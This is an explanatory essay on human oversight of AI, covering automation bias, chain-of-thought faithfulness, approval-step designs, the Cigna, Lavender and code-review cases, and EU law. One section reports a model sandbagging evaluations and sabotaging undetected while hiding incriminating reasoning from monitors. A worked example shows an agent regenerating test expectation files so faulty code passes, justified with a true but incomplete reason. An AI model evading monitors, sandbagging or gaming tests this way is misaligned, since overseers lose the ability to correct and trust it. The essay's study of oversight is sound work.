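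*Seeing the Reasoning*, an online study of 68 people verifying facts, similarly found that people were more likely to take an AI's advice when its reasoning was correct or when it sounded certain.

Agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf leave a record of steps rather than an argument. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people used such records to decide whether an agent had completed its task correctly. Six participants said they accepted a wrong result because the process seemed reasonable, and four cited the evidence displayed. They had examined and judged the reasoning rather than approving out of habit. But an agent can follow a sensible procedure and still get the wrong result, such as a booking for the wrong date.

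### Explanations under a time limit

An explanation can save time if the reviewer would otherwise have to work out the answer, but it also takes time to read. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft tested which effect is stronger. Participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission by accepting or rejecting automated advice. They decided after either 25 or 12 seconds, and were shown either more or less of the basis for the advice.

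People used the advice less accurately and felt a heavier workload when they had only 12 seconds. With more transparency, they were more accurate, trusted the system more and found it easier to use, but transparency didn't reduce the harm done by time pressure.

Explanations may still help people in a hurry. Suppose the shorter time limit lowers accuracy from 80% to 70% with little information and from 86% to 76% with more. Hurrying lowers accuracy by ten points in both cases, but the extra information still raises it by six points at either speed. Tatasciore and Loft conclude that time pressure can affect how people process even highly transparent information.

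If explanations help by making answers easier to check, the result might be different when people have time to check the explanation but not to solve the problem themselves. For example, someone with 12 seconds can trace a highlighted path that takes ten seconds but can't solve the maze, so the path should help hurried people more than unhurried ones. If an explanation takes 20 seconds to check, that person can only use it as a reason to trust the answer.

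Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) report in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that operators in a similar vehicle task who could choose their own level of transparency, and so how much to read, were no more accurate than those with a fixed level.

### Whether the displayed reasoning produced the answer

An explanation may also fail to describe how the system reached its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if the steps it gives are the ones that produced the answer. A formula for apartment prices is faithful because the formula is the model. A chain of thought is text that a language model generated, and it may not match the calculations that produced the answer.

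Researchers can't read those calculations directly, so they look for inconsistent behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes how a model might answer yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, giving a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real reason for the model's answer. The paper reports that models trained to produce long chains of thought were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

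In another common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model chooses C much more often with the hint, the hint influenced it. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint or presents the answer as the result of independent reasoning.

These experiments attracted most attention in 2025. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), one test of three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, found them much more faithful than ordinary models, but it used only hints about the user's opinion. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites two papers from that period whose titles sum up the disagreement: *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* and *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*, the second from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.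 Both can be right, because a model can use a one-line hint without mentioning it but has to write out the steps of a long task if it can't do the task otherwise.

Research in 2026 has turned to the question of when a model's written reasoning affects its answers. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers inserted a hint into the reasoning of three open models, let them continue, and collected 45,000 responses. The hints changed the answers, so the written reasoning did affect them, but the models didn't acknowledge the hints' influence.

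How much a model's answer depends on its reasoning also varies by language. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) altered the chains of thought of four open models in eight languages and measured how much the models' confidence in their original answers changed. The models tended to keep the answer they recalled in languages with a lot of training text, even when the reasoning was altered, and followed the reasoning more in languages with little. This difference was larger for questions about knowledge than for questions that require reasoning. A reviewer reading English may therefore see a chain of thought that had little influence on the answer, particularly for factual questions.

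### The decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

AI companies also use chains of thought to detect misbehaviour, usually by having a second AI system read them. Monitorability is how well a monitor can do this. It differs from faithfulness. *Lie to Me* explains that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves key factors out of its chain of thought.

In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo recalled when the company released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's system card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

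OpenAI found that Astra can control what it writes in its chain of thought better than Sol can, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that it hides messages inside ordinary-looking text.

These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, so they show what it can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is reassuring, but if the flags depended partly on reading the chain of thought, a less revealing chain could also have led to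 fewer flags.

Later models may show less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that several AI safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that repeats internal calculations without writing out each step. They were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that people can't follow a model's reasoning at all.

### What happens to a reviewer who checks carefully

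Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, how faithfully an explanation reflects the AI's reasoning matters less than whether the reviewer can verify the answer. If an AI finds the exit of a maze by some unknown method and then draws a path to it, the path doesn't show how the AI found the exit, but a person can still trace it to confirm that the exit is right.

The argument works only when the explanation contains everything the decision depends on. Suppose an agent asks to regenerate the files of expected results that a program's tests use for comparison, and explains that their format is out of date. The programmer opens the files, sees that the format is old, and approves. But the agent proposed the change because the tests were failing, and they were failing because the program had started to calculate invoices wrongly. The new files contain the wrong totals as the expected results,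 so the tests now pass.

The programmer checked the stated reason, as a good reviewer should, and the check made the request look safer. A careless reviewer would have made the same mistake, but with less reason to feel sure. The programmer needed to ask what else the command would change. Checking the stated reason more thoroughly wouldn't have helped, because it was true.

Suppose that 8 of the 20 harmful requests among the 1,000 in the earlier example come with a false reason and 12 with a true but incomplete one, while all the harmless requests come with true reasons. A reviewer who only checks whether the stated reasons are true can catch at most 8 of the 20 harmful requests, or 40%, however much time they spend.

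Checking the reasoning can also lead a careful reviewer to reject right answers. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports an experiment on models that had learned school mathematics only from valid chains of reasoning and had no incentive to hide anything. On problems like those in their training, right answers nearly always came with valid reasoning. On the hardest problems, which needed more steps than the models had been trained on, 31.6% of the right answers came with invalid reasoning, so a reviewer who rejected every answer with flawed reasoning would have rejected at least that share of the right answers. The paper cautions that the models may still have done useful reasoning internally.

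## What happens when people approve recommendations in seconds at work?

Some employers ask their staff to approve far more recommendations than they could properly check. Journalists and researchers have described three such cases in detail. In March 2023, the US news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how doctors at the health insurer Cigna refused claims in bulk. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), a report for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, describes how Israeli officers approved people as bombing targets in Gaza. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a company that had set out to double its output with AI.

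| | Insurance claims | Targets in Gaza | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Two months of 2022 | First weeks of the war, from October 2023 | January 2024 to April 2026 |
| Number of cases | Over 300,000 refusals | Up to 37,000 people marked | 196,212 pull requests |
| Time per case | 1.2 seconds on average | About 20 seconds, by one officer's account | No measurement |
| What the reviewer saw | No patient file | Enough to tell whether the target was a man | The proposed code |
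| What reviewers rejected | No figure | Women marked by mistake; no figure | No direct figure; unmerged requests rose from 9% to 15% |
| Who disputes the account | Cigna | The Israeli military | No dispute found, but the data are private |

### Insurance claims refused in batches

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), was a rule-based algorithm, not a model that learns from data. Cigna had listed the tests and treatments it would pay for with each illness. When a claim didn't match the list, the software recommended refusing payment, and a company doctor signed the refusals in batches.

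The 1.2 seconds per refusal is an average, and a doctor who signs a batch may not look at any single claim in it. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that 50 refusals took about ten seconds. At the average rate, the 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours. Five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or the work of more than 70 full-time doctors over the same two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said that reviewing every refusal manually would mean hiring many more doctors.

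By these accounts, Cigna had effectively made the decision when it put a test on the list. It added a test for nerve damage that it had been paying for without review, after estimating in 2014 that listing the test would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal.

The records that ProPublica saw count only refusals, according to former Cigna doctors. They don't show how often a doctor disagreed with the software and paid a claim, or how many of the refusals were wrong, so nobody can calculate from them what share of the software's mistakes the doctors caught.

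Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. It didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers. In a court filing, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", although software that applies a fixed list to every claim is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* quotes another filing, which said the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it.

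The courts haven't decided who is right. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let patients pursue claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty. The judge allowed these claims because Cigna's own rules required a doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). US judges assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true when ruling on a motion to dismiss, so the order doesn't confirm ProPublica's account. When both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in August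 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and the lawyers were still gathering evidence.

### Targets approved in 20 seconds

Abraham's account rests on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said a system called Lavender compared almost everyone in Gaza with known militants and rated how likely each person was to be a militant, from 1 to 100. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its choices and found 90% of them correct. The army then let officers rely on Lavender without looking at the underlying intelligence. In earlier wars, officers had cross-checked the evidence on each person, but they had only a few dozen senior commanders to examine.

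An officer identified as B. says in the full article (copied in the AI Incident Database) that he spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, because the army assumed that the armed groups included no women. He said he had "zero added value as a human", apart from being a stamp of approval.

His check could reveal that a woman had been marked by mistake, but not that the wrong man had been. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. A 10% error rate among the 37,000 people marked would mean 3,700 people were marked wrongly. The true number could be quite different, because the 10% came from a small sample, and B. said the army lowered the rating needed for an attack on days when it ran short of targets.

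Some of the officers defended the practice. One thought that verifying the identification of a suspected junior militant wasn't worth an intelligence officer's time, and accepted that some attacks would be mistakes. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. Abraham's publications had shared their material with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), and the IDF published its response to the newspaper. In it, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine every target independently.

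A directive doesn't show what officers did under pressure, so the statement about directives could be true even if B. described his own work accurately. The denial that such a system exists is harder to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that Abraham cites. In it, the head of a military AI centre described software that found "dangerous people" by comparing them with known militants. He also said people make the final decisions.

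Later analysts couldn't settle the dispute. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI about nine months into the war, judged that the military had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. It warned that outsiders can't fully test the reports without access to the military's systems. Critics quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argue that such systems are meant to produce more targets, not to choose them more precisely.

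Project Maven, which recommends targets to the US military, similarly lets an operator approve up to 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Conversation. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. The figures are for the operator's top speed and don't measure how many approvals were mistaken.

### Code review at twice the volume

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the pull requests each engineer merged per month. He and colleagues analysed the work of 802 developers there. By April 2026, active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company's total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but its number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

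| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Among pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with no written comment rose from about 56% to 69%. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three a month while approving twice as many without comment. Near the end of the study, the company began to let automated review approve some changes.

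Reviewers who left no comments weren't necessarily quick or careless, and the study didn't measure reading time. Reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on AI-written pull requests than on others of similar size by the same author in the same month. The decline in reviews with comments therefore doesn't seem to mean that reviewers paid less attention to AI-written code than to other code.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. But reviewing could get worse even if the merge rate stayed perfectly flat. Suppose 8% of changes are flawed, and reviewers reject 75% of the flawed changes and 3% of the sound ones. They approve about 91% of all changes, including 2 flawed ones per 100 submitted. If the flawed share doubles to 16% and reviewers reject only 37.5% of the flawed changes, they still approve about 91% of all changes,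 but that now includes 10 flawed ones per 100 submitted.

The revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers tend to undo changes that break something obvious. But undiscovered security holes don't lead to reverts, and developers often fix a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. The researchers estimate that developers' bug fixes grew 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

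The researchers also found that, in the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, rather than just repairing mistakes. But the comparison leaves out repairs by anyone except the change's original author and can't link a fix to the change that caused the fault. The company may also have labelled safer changes as AI-written more often than risky ones.

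### Whether more time would have changed the decisions

If the accounts are accurate, people in the insurance and targeting cases approved large numbers of recommendations in seconds. In the software case, human review and comments both became less common as volume grew. None of these cases shows that the same reviewers would have decided differently with more time.

One Cigna patient's appeal suggests that more time might not have changed the doctors' decisions. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a different Cigna doctor took a longer look but upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor reviewed his records and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. This is only one case, and ProPublica presumably chose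 it because the refusal looked wrong.

We can't tell from appeals how many of the 300,000 refusals were mistaken either. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. ProPublica later reported on a congressional letter to Cigna about a different set of refusals, for procedures that needed approval in advance. About 80% of those that were appealed were overturned, and the letter suggested that PxDx might be producing similar mistakes. But people are more likely to appeal a refusal that looks wrong, so a high success rate on appeal is weak evidence about the refusals that nobody challenged.

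A random sample would be more informative. If doctors with access to the full files re-examined 500 randomly chosen refusals and reversed 50, the estimated error rate would be 10%, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points. That would mean roughly 22,000 to 38,000 mistaken refusals out of 300,000. Isolating the effect of time would require some doctors to decide quickly and others slowly, all with the same files.

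More time on the same check would not have helped officers judge the targets in Gaza, because listening longer to a man's voice doesn't reveal whether he is a militant. Officers would also have needed the intelligence behind the rating and permission to act on their doubts. According to Abraham, the army had decided to accept a known error rate, so an officer who found a weak case might still have had little influence. Laboratory studies of time limits can't settle what would have helped these officers, because participants in those studies could see the case they were judging.

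### When the law treats an approval as real

ProPublica reported that insurance laws and regulations in many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Regulators expect the doctor to examine the patient's records and use medical judgement. The Maryland Insurance Administration said that a doctor who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to meet the state's requirements.

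European data protection law distinguishes decisions by whether a person had any real influence on the outcome. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that a contract requires and decisions to which the person has consented, but an organisation relying on either exception must still let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result.

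An employer might try to avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve". But the European data protection authorities' *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If PxDx worked as the former employees described, a doctor who signed 50 refusals without opening a file would fail this test. Cigna's US patients can't normally rely on European law, so the comparison only illustrates the standard.

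In its December 2023 ruling in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, so the score largely determined the outcome even if a person at the bank signed the refusal.

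The Court didn't say how strongly is too strongly. A court couldn't decide that from a high agreement rate alone, because careful and careless reviewers can have the same rate. It would also need to know what the reviewer examined and whether the reviewer could have refused.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border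 control.

These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Even then, similar cases in Europe would mostly fall outside Article 14. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and its list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary code review. For health insurance, the list includes assessing and pricing risk but not decisions on claims. The preamble also excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, which seems to describe PxDx.

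The article also doesn't set a minimum catch rate or review time. A company could warn its staff about automation bias, give them a button to override the system, and still employ reviewers who miss most errors. A minimum time wouldn't solve this, because a reviewer can leave a case open without reading it.

### Whether oversight rules excuse bad systems

Ben Green, a US researcher who studies government algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. They let an agency use a risky algorithm as long as a person supervises it. But research shows that people often can't do what the policies expect of them, so the requirement provides little protection. It also makes the algorithm look acceptable and draws attention away from whether the agency should use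 it at all.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one and present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

One reply to Green is that imperfect oversight can still prevent harm. Even the least informed reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment caught 45% of the unsafe requests. Green could accept this, since he asks for evidence that oversight works in the setting where an agency plans to use it. His argument is most convincing when nobody has tested the reviewers, or when the reviewers see almost nothing, as the former employees said of Cigna.

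Another reply, which the Cigna case suggests, is that a rule requiring human review gives people something to enforce. The judge let part of the patients' lawsuit proceed because, under Cigna's own rules, a doctor was supposed to evaluate the need for care. But the lawsuit began in 2023 and still hasn't produced a ruling on whether the reviews were adequate, so the rule has given the patients little protection so far.

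Green's alternative could become a formality too. According to a former Cigna executive, the company's legal department reviewed the idea for PxDx and said it was acceptable. That review was internal, whereas Green wants public scrutiny and published evidence. But public reviewers can also be short of time and depend on what an agency chooses to tell them.

### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation and responsibility, argues that a person in a complex automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", either by accident or by design. The person absorbs the blame when the whole system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her argument comes from a 2019 paper quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*.

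The insurance case shows how an approval step could have this effect. The refusal letters named the doctors who signed them, and ProPublica published several of those doctors' names. The letters didn't name the people who had compiled the list, decided to process refusals in batches or sent doctors monthly scorecards of how many cases they had handled.

But the person who approves doesn't always take the blame. The patients sued Cigna companies, not the doctors. After the reports on Lavender, some commentators blamed the machine. Experts interviewed for +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* objected that commanders had chosen how to use the system and how many civilian deaths to allow. Those commanders may escape scrutiny if the public blames the software or an officer who had 20 seconds per target.

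Elish's argument is also consistent with reviewers sometimes being at fault. An engineer who understands the code, has an hour to read a change and is free to reject it shares responsibility for approving an obvious mistake. But an officer who sees only enough to confirm that a target is a man can't tell that the phone belongs to someone else. The officer may still be responsible for taking part in such a procedure, but the people who designed it are responsible for leaving nobody able to catch the error.

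## Which changes to the approval step help people catch errors?

Designers have tried to improve the approval step by making reviewers think before answering, asking them about fewer actions, letting them set rules in advance, or hiding the AI's answer while they judge. Designers can also plant errors to keep reviewers alert, or hand routine checks to software.

A change to the approval step is worth making if it helps people catch a larger share of errors without making them reject too many correct recommendations or take too much time, and if they will keep using it. Few studies have measured all four outcomes. Continued use can't be assumed, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start with permission checks turned off.

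### Making the reviewer think first

Cognitive forcing designs make reviewers think before accepting a recommendation. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists or a pause before a diagnosis.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested changes to the approval step on 199 paid online workers in the US. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. Each choice had about ten options. A simulated AI suggested both answers, but it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

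Each participant worked with two randomly chosen designs. Some designs showed the suggestion and an explanation at once. The cognitive forcing designs made people click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer before seeing it. Results for these three designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them. The percentages are for the choice of which ingredient to remove.

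| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Would like to use the system often (1–5) | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Found the system complex (1–5) | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

Cognitive forcing raised the catch rate from 36% to 52%, but overall accuracy hardly changed. About half of the people who rejected a wrong suggestion under cognitive forcing chose another wrong ingredient. People also seem to have rejected a larger share of the good suggestions. The published averages imply an increase from about 28% to 33%, although a difference this small could be due to chance.

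On these estimates, d′, which measures how well people tell good suggestions from bad ones, rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. If people had only become stricter, they would have caught about 41% of the bad suggestions at the same rate of false rejections, so most of the improvement came from better discrimination. They still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI. When Buçinca and colleagues counted both choices together, people followed the AI's wrong answer 30% of the time without cognitive forcing and 26% with it, a difference that could also be due to chance.

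The experiment is only weak evidence that people dislike the designs that protect them best, although others cite it for that claim. People found the cognitive forcing designs more complex, but they didn't find the task harder, and their trust in the AI and wish to use the system were not significantly lower. The stronger finding is a correlation between liking and trusting the system and doing worse when the AI was wrong, but someone who follows wrong suggestions without noticing will probably rate the system highly whatever its design. The study also took only 15 minutes, so it can't show whether people would put up with these designs all day.

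The benefit may be smaller for people who don't enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who got both choices right rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy it, and from 3% to 6% among the rest. But on the ingredient choice alone, both groups improved by about the same amount.

For a programmer who answers 100 permission prompts a day, a 30-second wait at each one would add 50 minutes, whereas a click to reveal the agent's command would take about a second per prompt. But hiding the command makes little sense, because the programmer has to see it to judge it. The study's participants, by contrast, could work out from the photograph alone which ingredient to remove.

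### Stating a reason before approving

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose a version of cognitive forcing that suits agents better. Reviewers would record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. At high-stakes moments, they would also answer a short question, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Auditors could later read the recorded answers to see what the reviewer had considered. The paper doesn't test these ideas.

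The programmer in the earlier example, who is about to push a customer's password to a public repository, might answer the question with "origin is our private repository", which she could then check in seconds. But she might equally write "routine push, the tests pass", which is true but doesn't help her catch the error.

A more specific question, such as "Who will be able to read this code?", would be more likely to help. But the designers would need to know in advance that the destination matters in order to ask it at the right moment. If they knew that, the software could look up the address and display it instead of asking.

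Answering also takes time. At 20 seconds each, 100 answers a day would take 33 minutes, but five would take less than two minutes. People who see the same question 100 times a day would probably start pasting in the same reply. *Who Does What?* cites research suggesting that cognitive forcing can make automation bias worse and contribute to alert fatigue among physicians. These problems favour asking for reasons rarely.

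### Asking less often

*Oversight Has a Capacity* gives a mathematical argument for sending reviewers fewer requests. In its model, rules or a language model score each action's risk from 0 to 100. The system runs low-scoring actions itself and asks a person about the others. The chance that the person judges a dangerous request correctly is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where n is the number of requests the person has reviewed so far and C is their capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. The chance of a correct judgement then falls by two percentage points per request, reaching 20% at the 65th and staying there.

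The paper applied this formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Its author had labelled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when asking about all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

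The reviewers in this model were simulated, and the paper acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption about fatigue. The actions were also chosen to be difficult, so the high failure rates are weak evidence about ordinary work.

Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, 10 of them harmful and spread evenly, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25. A reviewer who sees all 100 catches an average of 5.6 harmful ones. If software runs 70 of the requested actions without approval, the reviewer sees only 30 and catches 99% of the harmful ones. If the software lets one harmful action run, the software and reviewer together stop 8.9 out of 10. If it lets five run, they stop only 5, which is worse than sending everything to the reviewer. In this example, asking for approval less often is safer only if the software lets through fewer than about 44% of the harmful actions.

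Real people may tire more slowly than this. If a reviewer's catch rate fell as it did for unchanging warnings in the phone-app study by Vance and colleagues, the reviewer would catch 65% of harmful requests over 100 prompts and 84% over the first 30. Asking less often would then be safer only if the software let through less than about 22% of the harmful actions. Breaks would lower this limit further because they restore some attention.

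Choosing which actions to ask people to approve is also partly a matter of opinion. In the paper, a language model judged the 125 actions in three roles. It rated 87 of them safe as a pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as a cautious reviewer.

### Letting users write the rules

Users could set rules in advance to reduce the number of prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this in the August 2026 experiment described earlier, in which people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that overreached in 7 of its 18 actions.

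In one group, 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | User approves every action | AI model decides what to ask about | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
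| Time per person, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment for differences between actions, people with rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach (±12 points) than people who approved every action. The difference between people with rules and people whose prompts an AI model had selected was less certain. All three groups let the assistant complete nearly all the actions their tasks required, so the lower catch rate with rules did not come with far fewer false rejections. The time saved could be due to chance.

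The rules seldom decided whether an action ran, because people set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask". Of the 245 overreaching actions in this group, the rules blocked 31, allowed 15 and sent the other 199 to users, who approved 133. Users had therefore approved 133 of the 148 that ran.

Their approval rate was probably high partly because cautious people who chose "never" weren't asked, which left more permissive people to answer the prompts. But this can't explain why the group as a whole blocked only 40%, since that figure includes the actions that "never" rules stopped. People may have felt that their rules already protected them and so read the prompts less carefully, but the experiment didn't test this. Nineteen of the 35 people joined after random assignment had ended, but they don't account for the gap, which was slightly larger without them, at 25 points.

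A "never" rule for private information would have blocked only overreach, because none of the tasks required access to it. But 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" and then approved 32 of the 46 requests they saw. If they had chosen "never", the group would have blocked 53% of all overreach instead of 40%. They could not have known this when they wrote their rules, so keeping the choice open was reasonable.

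Participants in all three groups reported about the same sense of control and willingness to use the assistant, so these ratings would have been a poor guide to which design protected them best.

Applying rules to real tools would also introduce errors that the experiment left out, because software has to decide which tools count as, say, deleting something. In a separate test of such software, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

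The paper suggests offering narrower rules based on the user's earlier decisions, such as always allowing messages to one recipient but asking about new ones. This is untested, but it could have helped the programmer with the public repository. If her rule had allowed pushes only to her company's private address, she would have seen a prompt showing the unusual new address.

### Judging separately from the AI

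Reviewers can avoid being influenced by a recommendation if they never see it. Berger and colleagues compared the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice, with a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI assess the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

For a task with two possible answers and independent errors, the expected accuracy is

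pH·pAI + pH·(1 − pAI)·pH + (1 − pH)·pAI·pH

In the earlier example, the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, so the terms are 0.56, 0.098 and 0.168, which sum to 0.826. This accuracy is higher than that of the AI alone (0.80) or the person with advice (0.788), but 38 in every 100 cases need a second person.

The researchers tested the idea on the same ten datasets they had used to measure how people take advice. They combined the recorded answers of people who had judged the cases without AI, so nobody actually worked in this way. The separate judgements were more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall.

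The improvement came from the cases where the person and the AI disagreed.

| | Person sees the advice | Second person decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (21 of every 100 cases): correct final answers | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong (13 of every 100 cases): correct final answers | 80% | 47% |
| Correct answers from both, per 100 cases | 17.5 | 21.0 |

A second person has no answer to defend, unlike someone whose first answer the AI has contradicted. The second person therefore accepts more of the AI's correct answers, but also more of its mistakes, partly because people often get the same cases wrong as an AI does.

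This procedure therefore raises accuracy but does not help people catch more of the AI's errors. Per 100 cases, it gains about 7.8 correct answers when the AI is right and loses about 4.3 when the AI is wrong. Showing people the advice is better if accepting a wrong answer from the AI does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

This procedure also takes a lot of staff time. A second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and the first person has to work through every case without help. A hospital could save senior doctors' time by having junior doctors judge first and bringing in senior ones only for disagreements. Berger and colleagues found that the least accurate people gained most when paired with a highly accurate second person. The procedure works badly when people are little better than chance. On a task where people working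 alone detected fake hotel reviews only 51% of the time, some groups who saw advice with explanations did better.

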